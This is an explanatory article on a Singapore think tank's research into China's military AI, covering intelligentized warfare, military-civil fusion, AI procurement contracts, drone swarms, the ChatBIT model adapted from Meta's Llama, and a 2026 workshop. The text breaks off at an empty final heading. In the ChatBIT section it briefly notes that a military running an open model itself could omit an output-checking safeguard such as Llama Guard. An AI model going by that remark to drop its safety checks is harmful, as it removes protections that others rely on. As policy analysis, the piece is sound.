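# RSIS on China's military AI and intelligentized warfare

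## RSIS and the Chinese idea of intelligentized warfare

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It grew out of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which opened in 1996, and is named after Singapore's first foreign minister. It offers master's degrees in subjects such as strategic studies and Asian studies, and its researchers write about security, mostly in Asia. They have long studied the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. In recent years, some of that work has covered artificial intelligence and what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI and the technologies that support it are central to sensing, deciding and striking. RSIS authors often spell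 the word "intelligentised".

IDSS is now one of the school's five research centres, and most of the work on this subject comes from there. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) lists ten programmes within the institute, two of which are relevant here. Researchers in the China Programme who write about the PLA approach it through its history and politics, while the Military Transformations Programme starts from the technology and examines how any armed force might use it. According to RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page, the programme dates from 2003 and covers new weapons out to about 2040, the relative strengths of rival militaries, and the rules that might govern disruptive technology.

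### The authors

Richard Bitzinger did much of the school's early work on China's arms industry. He was a senior fellow from 2006 to 2021 and ran the Military Transformations Programme from 2012 to 2018, according to *Richard Bitzinger*, a profile by the think tank ORCA. He died in October 2023, according to the journal Defence Studies, which later published a memorial article by his colleague and frequent co-author, Raska (2025), *A tribute to Richard Bitzinger*.

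Michael Raska studies how armed forces innovate and edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023) with Bitzinger. In January 2026 RSIS listed him as an assistant professor in the Military Transformations Programme, but by July he was no longer on its staff list. Manoj Harjani coordinates the programme and was previously a civil servant in Singapore's trade ministry and Centre for Strategic Futures. Mei Ching Liu, an associate research fellow in the programme, is a lawyer who once practised criminal litigation and now writes about regulating military technology.

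James Char, an assistant professor in the China Programme, studies Party-army relations and the PLA's reforms. Yang Zi is a research fellow in the programme whose subjects include civil-military relations and the history of Chinese intelligence. He was a doctoral student at the school when he contributed to *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, a set of essays on China's effort to join its civilian and defence economies. Daniel Balazs, also a research fellow in the programme, was a discussant on regional security at the workshop that Seow reported.

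### How far to trust each kind of publication

RSIS has no institutional position on the PLA. Its commentaries carry a notice that the views are the author's own, and its longer work is best read the same way. The texts differ in how much they were checked.

A research article in an academic journal deserves the most weight because outside referees normally review it before publication. The 2021 essays appeared in a journal, *Asia Policy*, but as a roundtable, which is a set of short contributions on a theme gathered by editors. The essays have footnotes and developed arguments, and fall somewhere between a research article and an informed essay.

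IDSS Papers are short signed analyses, often prompted by a summit or a new policy. The institute publishes more than two a week. A paper by Char on France and China, which RSIS dates to 19 December 2025, was number 125 for that year, and one by Liu on autonomous weapons, released on 30 March 2026, was already number 56. Because the papers are produced so quickly, they are good evidence of what a specialist thought at the time but weaker evidence for a disputed fact about Chinese capabilities.

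RSIS Commentaries are similar to newspaper opinion pieces, and some first ran in news outlets. Liu's piece on Iranian tactics against Israel ran on Channel News Asia on 20 June 2025 and reappeared three days later as an RSIS Commentary under almost the same title, so the two versions count as one source.

Workshop reports need the most care. A rapporteur, here Ian Seow, summarises what other people said, mostly in paraphrase and without their footnotes. Only one of the eight presenters at the February 2026 workshop, Yang, worked at RSIS. The others came from institutions in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Italy, the United States and Singapore. A claim cited to an RSIS report may therefore come from a guest speaker with no other connection to the school.

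The school also has working ties to Singapore's Ministry of Defence. Six of the 28 participants on Seow's list were ministry officials, though Seow records no remarks from them. According to RSIS, Raska has done research and teaching for the ministry, its science and technology agency and every branch of the Singapore Armed Forces. In 2017 Henrik Paulsson of the Military Transformations Programme prepared a report for the ministry on military innovation in East Asia. Bitzinger's 2021 essay cited the report as evidence that smaller militaries were building their own drones. Such links are ordinary for a defence think tank in a small country and are not evidence that officials shape its conclusions.

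### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military writers describe their military's modernisation in three stages. Mechanization builds a force's strength around tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects those machines through sensors, networks and data links, so that a ship can fire at a target only a distant aircraft can see. People still interpret the data and make the decisions at this stage. In the third stage, intelligentization, software takes over some of the interpretation and decision-making, and uncrewed machines carry out more of the action.

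The stages overlap, and Chinese officials have been fairly open about this. In its July 2019 defence white paper, the government described war as moving towards informatized forms, with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". It also conceded that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing, which is the first stage.

The next major text is *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from China's National Defense University. According to Mayer (2025) in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, the 2020 edition marked a decisive turn by replacing informatization, which had shaped PLA thinking since the 1990s, with intelligentized warfare as the main model of future conflict. His judgement warrants some caution because he is a doctoral student in business administration writing a four-page article, and "codifying" is a strong word for an officers' teaching text that lacks the force of an order or a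 regulation. The book is better evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers to expect than of how its units fight.

In October 2022, China's leader Xi Jinping used his report to the Party's 20th National Congress to call for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to advance together, and for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat forces. *China and AI-Military Integration*, by Jingdong Yuan, who teaches at the University of Sydney and is not on the RSIS staff, treats the congress as the mandate for the PLA's current shift from network-centric warfare to modernisation built on AI and automation. Yuan also explains why intelligentization, the third stage, appeals to Chinese analysts. They see a chance to "overtake on a curve", a driving metaphor for passing the leader at a bend in the road. The United States has a long lead in informatized war, but if AI changes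 what wins battles, some of that lead may stop mattering, and a force that never caught up could still compete.

Skipping informatization would be difficult. Software that recognises targets needs a steady supply of sensor data and links to carry its results to a weapon, and informatization provides both. A force with poor networks can buy AI-enabled drones, but it will struggle to make them work together. The official formula of pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time is therefore more plausible than going straight to intelligentization.

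### Bitzinger's definition

The clearest definition from an RSIS author is in Bitzinger's essay for the 2021 roundtable. He defined intelligentized warfare as the "operationalization" of AI and its enabling technologies for military applications. His examples of these technologies are cloud computing, big data analytics, quantum computing and autonomous systems.

Bitzinger argued that this differs markedly from the PLA's earlier concept, which he called "informationized warfare". Under the earlier concept, better surveillance and command networks served mainly to make the PLA's existing weapons more effective. The contrast is useful but less sharp than he suggested. Cloud computing and data analytics are information systems too, and a program that sorts radar returns for a human operator could fit either concept.

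The definition also lists technologies more than it describes a way of fighting, so an army that used AI only to order spare parts would meet it. Raska (2026) offers a stricter test in *Caught Between*, although he was writing about Western militaries. He writes that armed forces that "bolt AI" onto their existing model of war, without changing their doctrine or force design, may simply do the old things faster. On that view, "intelligentized" should describe only a military that has reorganised around the technology.

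The passage defining intelligentized warfare in Bitzinger and colleagues has a single footnote, at the end of the contrast with informationized warfare. It cites page 161 of the Pentagon's 2020 annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, and no Chinese text. That does not make Bitzinger wrong, and the Pentagon's analysts do read Chinese sources. But the RSIS definition is probably a restatement of the American view rather than independent Asian confirmation of it.

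### Systems confrontation

All three stages rest on a theory of how modern wars are won. PLA writers see an armed force as a system of connected parts, and war as a contest between two such systems. A side wins by breaking the links that let the enemy's parts work together, so that even intact ships and aircraft become useless. At the February 2026 workshop, Bich Tran of the Military Transformations Programme asked how China's idea of fighting across several domains compares with the American one. According to Seow's summary, Yang answered that the Chinese approach is rooted in "systems-of-systems confrontation". It depends on integrating the military services, and the PLA is prioritising command systems that gather better intelligence and speed up decisions.

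Suppose a force wants to hit a warship far out at sea. A satellite photographs the area, and a data link carries the image to a command post. Officers there decide which shape in the image is the warship and which launcher should fire. A second link carries the order and the coordinates to the launcher. The missile then has to find the ship, which has moved in the meantime.

AI can help with nearly every step. Image-recognition software can distinguish the warship from fishing boats and tankers. A planning program can compare the available launchers and recommend one in seconds. A missile with a good enough seeker can identify its target at the end of its flight even if it has lost contact with the command post.

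The defender may only need to jam one of the two data links, rather than destroy the launcher, because the missile won't be launched without coordinates. Most links in such a chain are radio signals, which can be jammed. This is presumably why Yang also stressed electromagnetic dominance, which the PLA considers essential to having better information than the enemy.

AI shortens the attacker's chain, leaving the defender less time to break it, and lets some weapons continue an attack after a link is broken. It also creates new targets, because a force has to protect the computing power it relies on. Bitzinger's essay quotes a 2019 conference paper by Sarah Kirchberger, which pointed out that naval forces drawing on many sensors need immense computing power to interpret the data, as well as secure links to share it.

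### An unsettled term

The PLA does not appear to have one settled definition of intelligentized warfare, and outside accounts differ in emphasis. Bitzinger's focuses on a set of technologies. Mayer finds a broader idea in the 2020 textbook. It includes cognitive operations, which target an opponent's perceptions and will, and cooperation between people and machines to make better decisions sooner. Yuan's summary stresses automation.

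The accounts differ most on who makes decisions. Bitzinger illustrated the military use of AI with a passage from a 2018 RSIS working paper on smaller militaries, in which Nah Liang Tuang imagined one soldier overseeing several armed drones and intervening only when they needed to use lethal force. In that scenario, the machines make the routine decisions. As Mayer reads the PLA textbook, AI would instead help senior commanders decide faster and watch their subordinates more closely, in an army that already leaves junior officers little discretion. Both would count as intelligentized warfare under Bitzinger's definition, but they would need different equipment and officers, and in a systems confrontation the centralised force would suffer more from losing its link to headquarters.

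## The 2020–2021 study of military-civil fusion

Commercial firms develop most of the technology behind intelligentized warfare, so the PLA needs a way to get it from them. Under Xi Jinping, China has pursued this through military-civil fusion (MCF), a national strategy of joining the civilian and defence economies. According to RSIS's *Military-Civil Fusion and the Chinese People's Liberation Army* (2020), the school's China Programme held a workshop on the strategy on 7 February 2020. Three of the workshop papers became the January 2021 roundtable by Bitzinger and colleagues. Yoram Evron, who teaches Chinese studies at the University of Haifa in Israel, was the only roundtable contributor from outside RSIS.

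All three expected military-civil fusion to progress slowly. Bitzinger based his doubts on the history of earlier schemes, Evron on the way the PLA buys weapons, and Yang on China's state secrets rules.

### Earlier attempts at integration

MCF is a more ambitious form of civil-military integration (CMI), the practice of sharing technology, staff and plants between civilian and defence industry. Bitzinger wrote that CMI can happen at three levels. A single facility can make military and civilian goods with the same workers and machines. A firm can keep its production lines apart but share managers, labour and equipment between them. Across a whole sector, such as shipbuilding or aerospace, companies can draw on the same research and production methods. Bitzinger reported growing support for sector-wide integration. This level probably matters most for AI, because software can move from a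 commercial laboratory to a military one without the two sharing a building.

China had tried versions of military-civil fusion for decades. Yang starts in 1964, when Mao Zedong's government feared war with both the United States and the Soviet Union and began moving defence factories into the interior. This "Third Front" eventually took in nearly half of China's defence production, and most accounts now treat it as a costly failure.

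By the 1980s, the weapons factories had too little work, so they turned to consumer goods. In the mid-1990s, former weapons factories were making 70% of China's taxis and about 65% of its motorcycles. Bitzinger found that this did little for the PLA. Many of the factories lost money, and technology mostly flowed from military to civilian use ("spin-off"). The PLA needed the reverse ("spin-on"). Aircraft makers acquired advanced machine tools for building airliners, but the terms of sale barred military use.

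From the mid-1990s, the government made spin-on an explicit aim. Shipbuilding was one of the clearest successes. Chinese yards formed partnerships with Japanese, South Korean and German firms, learned modern design and modular construction, and more than doubled their capacity. Most of the country's warships came from the same yards, so the navy got better ships too. In aviation, by contrast, separate enterprises built civilian and military aircraft in separate plants, and the technologies had little in common, except in helicopters and perhaps transport planes.

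Bitzinger judged that the efforts up to 2017 had achieved much less than the government expected. He cited an estimate by Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese defence economy, that less than 1% of commercial high-tech firms had ever done defence work. Companies guarded their intellectual property, the military guarded its secrets, and the authorities had no workable plan for bringing the two together. Shipyards had an advantage because they already did both civilian and military work, but the PLA would have to bring in most technology companies from outside the defence sector.

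### Xi's gamble

Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and created a powerful commission to oversee it in 2017. Bitzinger thought the new policy differed from the old in several ways. Civilian firms would sell directly to the PLA and give it access to fourth industrial revolution (4IR) technologies such as AI, robotics and quantum computing. Private companies would also acquire foreign technology on the PLA's behalf, and the policy would serve a larger plan to make China a technological superpower.

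The claim about direct sales is shakier than the others. Bitzinger wrote that China was encouraging nondefence companies to make such sales "for the first time", and his footnote cites a 2019 article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Evron, writing in the same roundtable, reports that the government ordered military purchasing to be opened to civilian enterprises in 2005, especially for spare parts and components. Xi mainly gave an existing idea more political weight.

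Bitzinger called MCF a gamble because even good commercial technology has to be adapted for military use, which takes money and effort. Private firms might never get clearance for sensitive projects and could end up supplying minor components. He still expected Xi to persist, since retreat would damage Xi's authority. His position was reasonable in 2021, but it's hard to test because he never said what would count as success.

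### How the PLA buys weapons

Evron asked whether military-civil fusion (MCF) helps the People's Liberation Army (PLA) get enough equipment of the right quality, on time and within budget, and keep it working throughout its service life. His test therefore covers every phase of procurement: stating what the military needs, developing or importing it, manufacturing it, deploying it and maintaining it. A country could close the technological gap with its rivals and still fail this test if its new weapons arrived late or kept breaking down.

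Chinese policy concentrates on research and development. Document no. 91, a government document from December 2017, gives its longest section to innovation and has no separate section on manufacturing or maintenance. Evron's explanation is that civilians have most to offer in research. Chinese scientists had worked on military projects before, so the barriers were lower than in industry. Civilian organisations also have easier access to foreign expertise and to dual-use (civilian and military) technology, which foreign governments might not let a Chinese arms maker buy.

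In manufacturing, the civilian role shrinks as the work becomes more secret and expensive. State-owned conglomerates assemble finished weapons and build their main systems, such as engines and avionics. Civilian companies mostly make parts and process materials. A private firm might supply the processors or composite panels for a drone, but a state-owned company would build the aircraft.

The government tried to attract more firms. The PLA opened a procurement website in 2015 where companies could see what it wanted and submit proposals. By mid-2019, 32 special industrial bases were offering favourable terms for joint military and civilian work. Sichuan province promised to pay companies 2% of their research spending on military-civil fusion products, up to 10 million renminbi. Yet in early 2019 only about 2,000 civilian enterprises held licences to supply the defence system.

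Evron blamed a mixture of law, bureaucracy and self-interest. Getting a supplier's licence took up to half a year, and probably much longer. Military and civilian products followed different technical standards, and companies held back know-how because the law did little to protect their intellectual property. Some of the obstruction was deliberate. Evron cited a 2019 analysis in the Chinese legal newspaper Fazhi Ribao, which accused the bodies responsible of blocking new legislation or using it to expand their own authority.

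MCF also did not change how the PLA paid its main suppliers. The PLA still covered a state-owned company's costs and added 5% profit. Under that formula, a company that cut the cost of a system from 100 million renminbi to 80 million would reduce its profit from 5 million to 4 million. Evron concluded that MCF would mostly benefit a few high-priority projects, such as jet engines, aircraft carriers and command systems. Most PLA units, which use less sophisticated equipment, would still depend on the old procurement system.

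### Secrecy as a gatekeeper

Yang examined one barrier to private companies, which need three certificates before they can bid for much defence work. The secrecy certificate comes first and is the hardest to get. An applicant must be at least three years old, with no direct foreign investment and no more than 20% indirect foreign investment. Its directors and senior managers must be Chinese citizens without foreign residence rights or foreign spouses, and people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as foreign for this purpose. The company must also set up a secrecy committee, train its staff and pass a site inspection. If it fails the inspection, it must wait six months before reapplying.

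Universities face similar demands. A university that wants classified work must set up a secrecy commission under its Communist Party committee, chaired by the university's Party secretary or president. Responsibility then passes down through schools and departments to individual project groups, each of which must put someone in charge of secrecy.

The university then sorts classified jobs into core, important and ordinary posts. Staff in core posts undergo a new background check every year. After leaving, they face strict controls on foreign travel and dealings with foreign organisations for at least three years, or five if they worked on nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. These rules are a burden on academics, who often move between employers and countries. According to an article in the secrecy authorities' own journal, university staff shared information too freely and most universities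 lacked secure communications.

Yang argued that the system also keeps out useful companies, particularly small ones, which fear losing business if they comply. State-owned defence firms worsened the problem by demanding secrecy certificates from private bidders even for unclassified products. The standard certificate doesn't cover information systems integration, so a company doing that work needs another one.

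His figures are harder to interpret because they don't separate the firms that secrecy turned away from those that never wanted military customers. Of an estimated 500,000 companies that could contribute to the defence industry, less than 1% took part in MCF. But by 2016, private and other nonstate organisations made up about two-thirds of the companies holding the secrecy certificate, so they were clearly able to get one.

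Evron's and Yang's findings are also in tension, which neither essay discusses. Evron saw access to foreign expertise as the main value of civilian organisations. Yang expected the secrecy rules to favour firms with weak foreign links and exclude those with strong ones. If both were right, China was shutting out some of the companies best placed to supply what the PLA most wanted from MCF.

### The comparison with the United States, Israel and India

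Evron and Bitzinger took the subject further in a 2023 book comparing China with the United States, Israel and India. They concluded that fusion is difficult in general, because armed forces and commercial firms have different priorities and many firms are reluctant to work with the military.

The difficulties vary by country. Israel's defence establishment is too small to develop every new technology itself, but it has close ties to the country's high-tech companies. In the United States, military and civilian technology remained separate despite earlier integration in aerospace and computing, and the authors thought it too soon to judge newer programmes. India wants both well-equipped forces and self-sufficiency in arms, and these aims can conflict. The authors found mixed results in China.

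They concluded more broadly that state-directed economies such as China's and India's may suffer from a culture that hinders innovation, while the United States and Israel encourage entrepreneurs and risk-taking. This is less convincing than the 2021 essays. Evron had described China's civilian organisations as more efficient than their military counterparts and more attentive to what the PLA wanted. This suggests that the licences, pricing rules and state monopolies separating those organisations from the military were a bigger obstacle than national culture.

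### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The essays relied heavily on Chinese policy documents and official estimates. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at actual purchases. The three, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, collected 2,857 public notices from January 2023 to December 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related defence contracts.

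The researchers first searched procurement documents for terms such as "machine learning" and "unmanned". They then checked each candidate with a second list of keywords and, separately, with an OpenAI language model. If the two checks gave different results, a person decided. The model also extracted the winners, prices and rival bidders, and the researchers verified a sample by hand.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They classed a company as a "nontraditional vendor" if it reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

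| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The 410 figure is an estimate based on the average contract value and the share of notices without a price. On these figures, the nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed spending. State-owned enterprises received 63% of the money.

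Almost half of the research contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing military ties. Other institutions, mostly civilian universities, won about 220 contracts, or 14% of the total for the 338 organisations. Some did plainly military work. Tsinghua University, for example, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rates as "low risk" in its tracker of defence links, won one for software to help uncrewed platforms navigate.

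McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only public notices, which exclude classified purchases, and that some notices from early 2023 are missing. About a quarter of the notices give no price. The rest total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

The definition of "AI-related" is also broad, covering hardware that might enable AI and ordinary-sounding data processing. The researchers did not classify organisations that won only one contract, so the table omits more than 1,200 contracts. The private share of the whole set could be higher or lower than half.

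Ownership is another weak point, since the classification relies on what companies say about themselves. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital, the nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were its own executives. The nontraditional vendor category therefore includes some firms close to the state.

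### How the doubts of 2021 have held up

Even with these limits, the contracts suggest that private firms have a larger part in military AI than the 2021 essays imply. They don't show that China integrates its civilian and defence sectors better than the United States does, because CSET collected no American figures. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared the two countries in April 2025 and found that China does not lead. The two findings are compatible, because China can widen its range of suppliers and still trail the United States, which started with a wider range.

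Evron quoted Chinese official sources as saying that less than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016, while over 90% of American military technology was dual-use. These older figures don't establish how far behind China was, because they compare a share of companies with a share of technologies.

Evron expected state conglomerates to keep the largest and most sensitive work, and they largely have. McFaul and colleagues found that they still win the most valuable AI contracts and are still protected from competition for major weapons. Evron also expected civilian companies to stay near the bottom of the supply chain, which has proved less accurate. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker established in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying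 the PLA with a complete weapons system. Tengden did not rely on the market alone, though. Its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it.

The sale fits a forecast Yang made before his essay appeared. RSIS's *Has China Gone Into Stealth Mode with Its Military-Civil Fusion Plans?* (2020) records his view that the next five-year plan would probably give private companies a greater role in key defence projects. It's harder to tell whether his argument about secrecy was right. Public notices cover the part of the market where secrecy matters least, so private firms' success there is weak evidence about classified work. According to CSET, a public contract can lead to invitations to bid for nonpublic ones, but its data cannot show how often this happens for private firms.

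Bitzinger thought China was unlikely to abandon MCF, and Yang called it a "permanent fixture for years to come". They were right that the aim would last, but the term has become less prominent. China's last two five-year plan outlines make little or no mention of MCF, and CSET found that officials were using the term less in public while their goals stayed the same. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California research institute, describes the new approach as "national strategic integration", which is broader than MCF and joins the most strategic parts of the economic, technological, military and security systems. A drop in official references to MCF is therefore poor evidence that the PLA has stopped seeking civilian technology.

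Evron also warned that MCF would alarm the countries whose technology it depended on, and it has. *Military-civil fusion*, a page from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon updated its list of companies supporting China's military on 8 June 2026. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, and *Role of Military Civil Fusion* (2025), an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, lists reliance on foreign semiconductors as an obstacle to the PLA's progress. But McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions as of September 2025. Many of the PLA's newer suppliers may therefore still be able to buy foreign technology that its older suppliers cannot.

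## Assessments of how well the Chinese military can use AI

A contract for AI software shows that the PLA has paid for it, but not that a unit can fight with it. An older RSIS framework, in Raska's *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (2020), helps to separate the two. It compares how China, Russia and the United States turn new technology into military power.

### Raska's framework

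Raska placed each country on three axes, and each axis has three stages.

| Axis | Least ambitious | Intermediate | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Emulation: copying another military's tools and methods | Adaptation: adjusting existing tools and methods | Innovation: developing new technologies, tactics and structures |
| Technology | Speculation: seeing that a technology might solve a military problem | Experimentation: testing it in special units and laboratories | Implementation: adopting it and refining it |
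| Organization | Exploration: first attempts to build expertise | Modernization: steady upgrades to existing forces | Transformation: disruptive change that serves a long-term strategy |

A country can be further along one axis than another. Raska, for example, thought the United States led in concepts and technology but was relatively slow to reorganise around them.

He took the technology axis and a list of signs that implementation has begun from the American strategist Thomas Mahnken. The signs include new units, revised doctrine, funding for the new concept, career paths for the people who will use the technology, and field exercises with it.

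Raska also sorted arms producers into tiers. "Critical innovators" work at the technological frontier, "adapters and modifiers" rework advanced technology, and "copiers" and "reproducers" build what already exists. He judged that China was still mostly a "fast follower", always catching up, or a niche innovator, as with the ballistic missile that the PLA designed to hit aircraft carriers. Western companies remained ahead in engines, navigation, defence electronics and high-end composites. China's state-owned arms makers faced no real competition at home.

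The verdict now holds better for some technologies than for others because it covered the arms industry as a whole, and a country can be weak in jet engines but strong in software. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes China as a leader in facial recognition and competitive with the United States in large language models, though still behind at the frontier.

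Raska addressed AI more directly in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium run by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. He argued that military improvements had mostly been gradual despite four decades of talk about an information-technology revolution in war. He expected AI to spread faster, partly because the United States now faced a rival able to pursue its own version and partly because commercial firms were developing the technology. But he thought success would depend less on the technology than on steady funding, organisational expertise and the agility to change. *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), edited by Raska and Bitzinger, extended the subject to several countries, although Qi Haotian wrote the chapter on China.

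### Drone swarms as a test case

Drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate, are a good test of the 2020 framework. Raska did not apply the framework to swarms, so the comparison below and its conclusion are not his.

The PLA's work on drone swarms is well past speculation. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found many Chinese military studies on how swarms can plan routes, hold formation and divide up targets. They also cite a January 2026 state television report on tests with real drones at the National University of Defense Technology. According to the report, one operator could control more than 200 drones.

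The signs of implementation are patchier:

- **New units.** China's September 2025 military parade included "unmanned intelligent" forces. In April 2024, the PLA also created an Information Support Force to run its networks. Swarms will need those networks, but the force is not a swarm unit.
- **Doctrine.** The PLA's 2020 textbook made intelligentized warfare its main model of future conflict, but that is far more general than a doctrine for swarms.
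- **Career paths.** In June 2025, the Information Support Force gained its own engineering university. Its ten majors include big data and "intelligent vision", and it will train technical officers.
- **Exercises.** According to Seow, Yang told the February 2026 workshop that drones increasingly appear in joint exercises. He described the PLA's training with swarms as experimental.

On this evidence, swarms are in late experimentation. Wang and colleagues similarly call them an active area of development rather than a mature capability. On the organization axis, the PLA is probably modernizing, since it appears to be adding drones to its existing forces rather than rebuilding them around drones.

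A weakness of the framework is that a government can choose to display or hide most of the signs it uses. A parade unit that cannot fight would make the PLA look more advanced than it is, and a secret swarm regiment would make it look less advanced.

### ChatBIT

Language models are harder to judge than drones because they can't be shown in a parade. In June 2024, researchers affiliated with the PLA presented ChatBIT, a model for military use. They built it on Llama-2-13b, an "open" model from the American company Meta that anyone can download and modify. Llama-2-13b has 13 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. According to *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025), the researchers meant ChatBIT to help with battlefield intelligence, situational awareness and operational decisions.

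Acen gives no test results for ChatBIT and does not report that any PLA unit has used it. ChatBIT is therefore evidence only that a research team adapted a foreign model, which counts as experimentation on Raska's technology axis.

The commentary is mainly about regulation. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little control over a model once people had downloaded it. In November 2024, Meta began allowing American government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence. Acen wants early-warning systems for suspicious military uses of open models, voluntary disclosure of state projects, technical safeguards and closer cooperation among Asian governments. Acen had recently finished a master's degree at RSIS and was an intern in the Military Transformations Programme until May 2025, so the piece doesn't necessarily represent the views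 of RSIS's senior researchers.

The proposed safeguards would probably not stop a military. Acen's examples include Llama Guard, a separate program that checks a model's output for harmful content. A military running the model on its own computers could leave Llama Guard out.

Chinese companies now release the strongest open models, so the PLA needs Meta's much less. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had already asked suppliers for systems using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Acen's general concern still applies, since a Chinese open model is just as hard to police, but pressure on American developers would now achieve less. The United States has more leverage over hardware, because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips and the PLA also requested chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

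### The February 2026 workshop

RSIS's China Programme held its workshop on AI and China's security strategy on 24 February 2026. Char chaired the second of three sessions, which covered the PLA's readiness. The speakers were Yang and a guest, Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University.

Yang said that people discussing the war in Ukraine usually focus on what it means for Taiwan's defence and pay less attention to what China is learning from it. By his account, Chinese observers were unimpressed by Russia's outdated command system and the poor coordination between its services. They were struck by how often cheap drones destroyed expensive equipment, and were particularly interested in how Ukraine combined drones with crewed forces. They also noted that Russia made limited use of electronic warfare, such as jamming, against those drones.

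Yang inferred that the PLA was probably working on three things as a result:

- **Command.** It would use AI to coordinate crewed and uncrewed forces, improve its wargames and run more exercises with uncrewed systems.
- **Electronic warfare.** It would strengthen its ability to jam and disrupt an enemy's systems.
- **Logistics.** It would use AI to predict what units need, and drones to deliver medical and other supplies and help with construction. Yang said recent exercises by the PLA's logistics force reflected this.

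Other research supports parts of this. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had asked suppliers for software to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images quickly, a library of jamming algorithms, and ways to counter an enemy's jamming. Wang and colleagues found that local units of the army, navy and air force reported using AI to manage warehouses.

The war in Ukraine offers the PLA fewer lessons about swarms. Wang and colleagues point out that people still fly most of the drones there by hand, and that the drones do not coordinate with one another. The PLA can learn from the war how useful cheap drones are, but it will have to find out for itself whether hundreds of them can work together under fire.

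Wilder thought the PLA had a poor record in military intelligence. He said it had been unaware of North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon, had a limited understanding of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and had no warning of the American attack on Venezuela in 2026. A Chinese delegation had reportedly left Venezuela only hours before that attack. He rated the PLA's hacking and human spies more highly.

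Wilder expected China to use AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, automate break-ins to other countries' networks and produce deepfakes. AI could also sift large volumes of intercepted messages, images and agents' reports. But software alone is unlikely to fix the way the PLA's overlapping intelligence agencies handle information. When Nishant Rajeev of RSIS asked about them, Wilder said that they share little with one another and that information often goes straight to Xi, which creates bottlenecks.

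Char wondered whether this reluctance to share, rather than bad analysis, explained some of the failures on Wilder's list. An AI program that reads satellite images faster will help an agency with too few analysts, but it won't help if another agency is withholding the images.

Char also agreed with Yang that the PLA may suffer from a degree of technological determinism, in this case the belief that the side with the best technology will win. He said that morale, leadership and a reason to fight matter too. He urged Yang to look more closely at whether PLA personnel have the training to use AI well.

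### The purges

In January 2026, the month before the workshop, Xi removed two of his most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Char asked how the removals might affect the PLA's intelligence work and its approach to AI. Wilder replied that poor leaders can waste good intelligence, with or without AI. He advised watching whether Xi values political loyalty above professional competence, because officers who fear seeming disloyal may stop questioning the official view.

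On 28 August, China formally removed both generals from the state Central Military Commission. According to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), this left Xi and one other active member on a commission that once had seven. The other member, General Zhang Shengmin, joined the Party's Politburo in October and also holds a post overseeing discipline in the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

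The gaps extend below the commission. Newly promoted generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to observers cited in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The navy's commander and the air force's political commissar both missed the Party's October plenum. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), summarising an analysis in The Diplomat, treats their absence as a sign that their careers are probably over.

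None of this shows that the purges have slowed the PLA's adoption of AI, and Seow does not report Char or Wilder claiming that they have. Senior officers need to sponsor new technology and change how units train, which is harder when they keep being purged. But the purges could also make AI more attractive to Xi. Nouwens (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persists at the top, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around officers who might be disloyal. Nouwens thinks such a system is still a distant prospect.

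### What the PLA asks companies for

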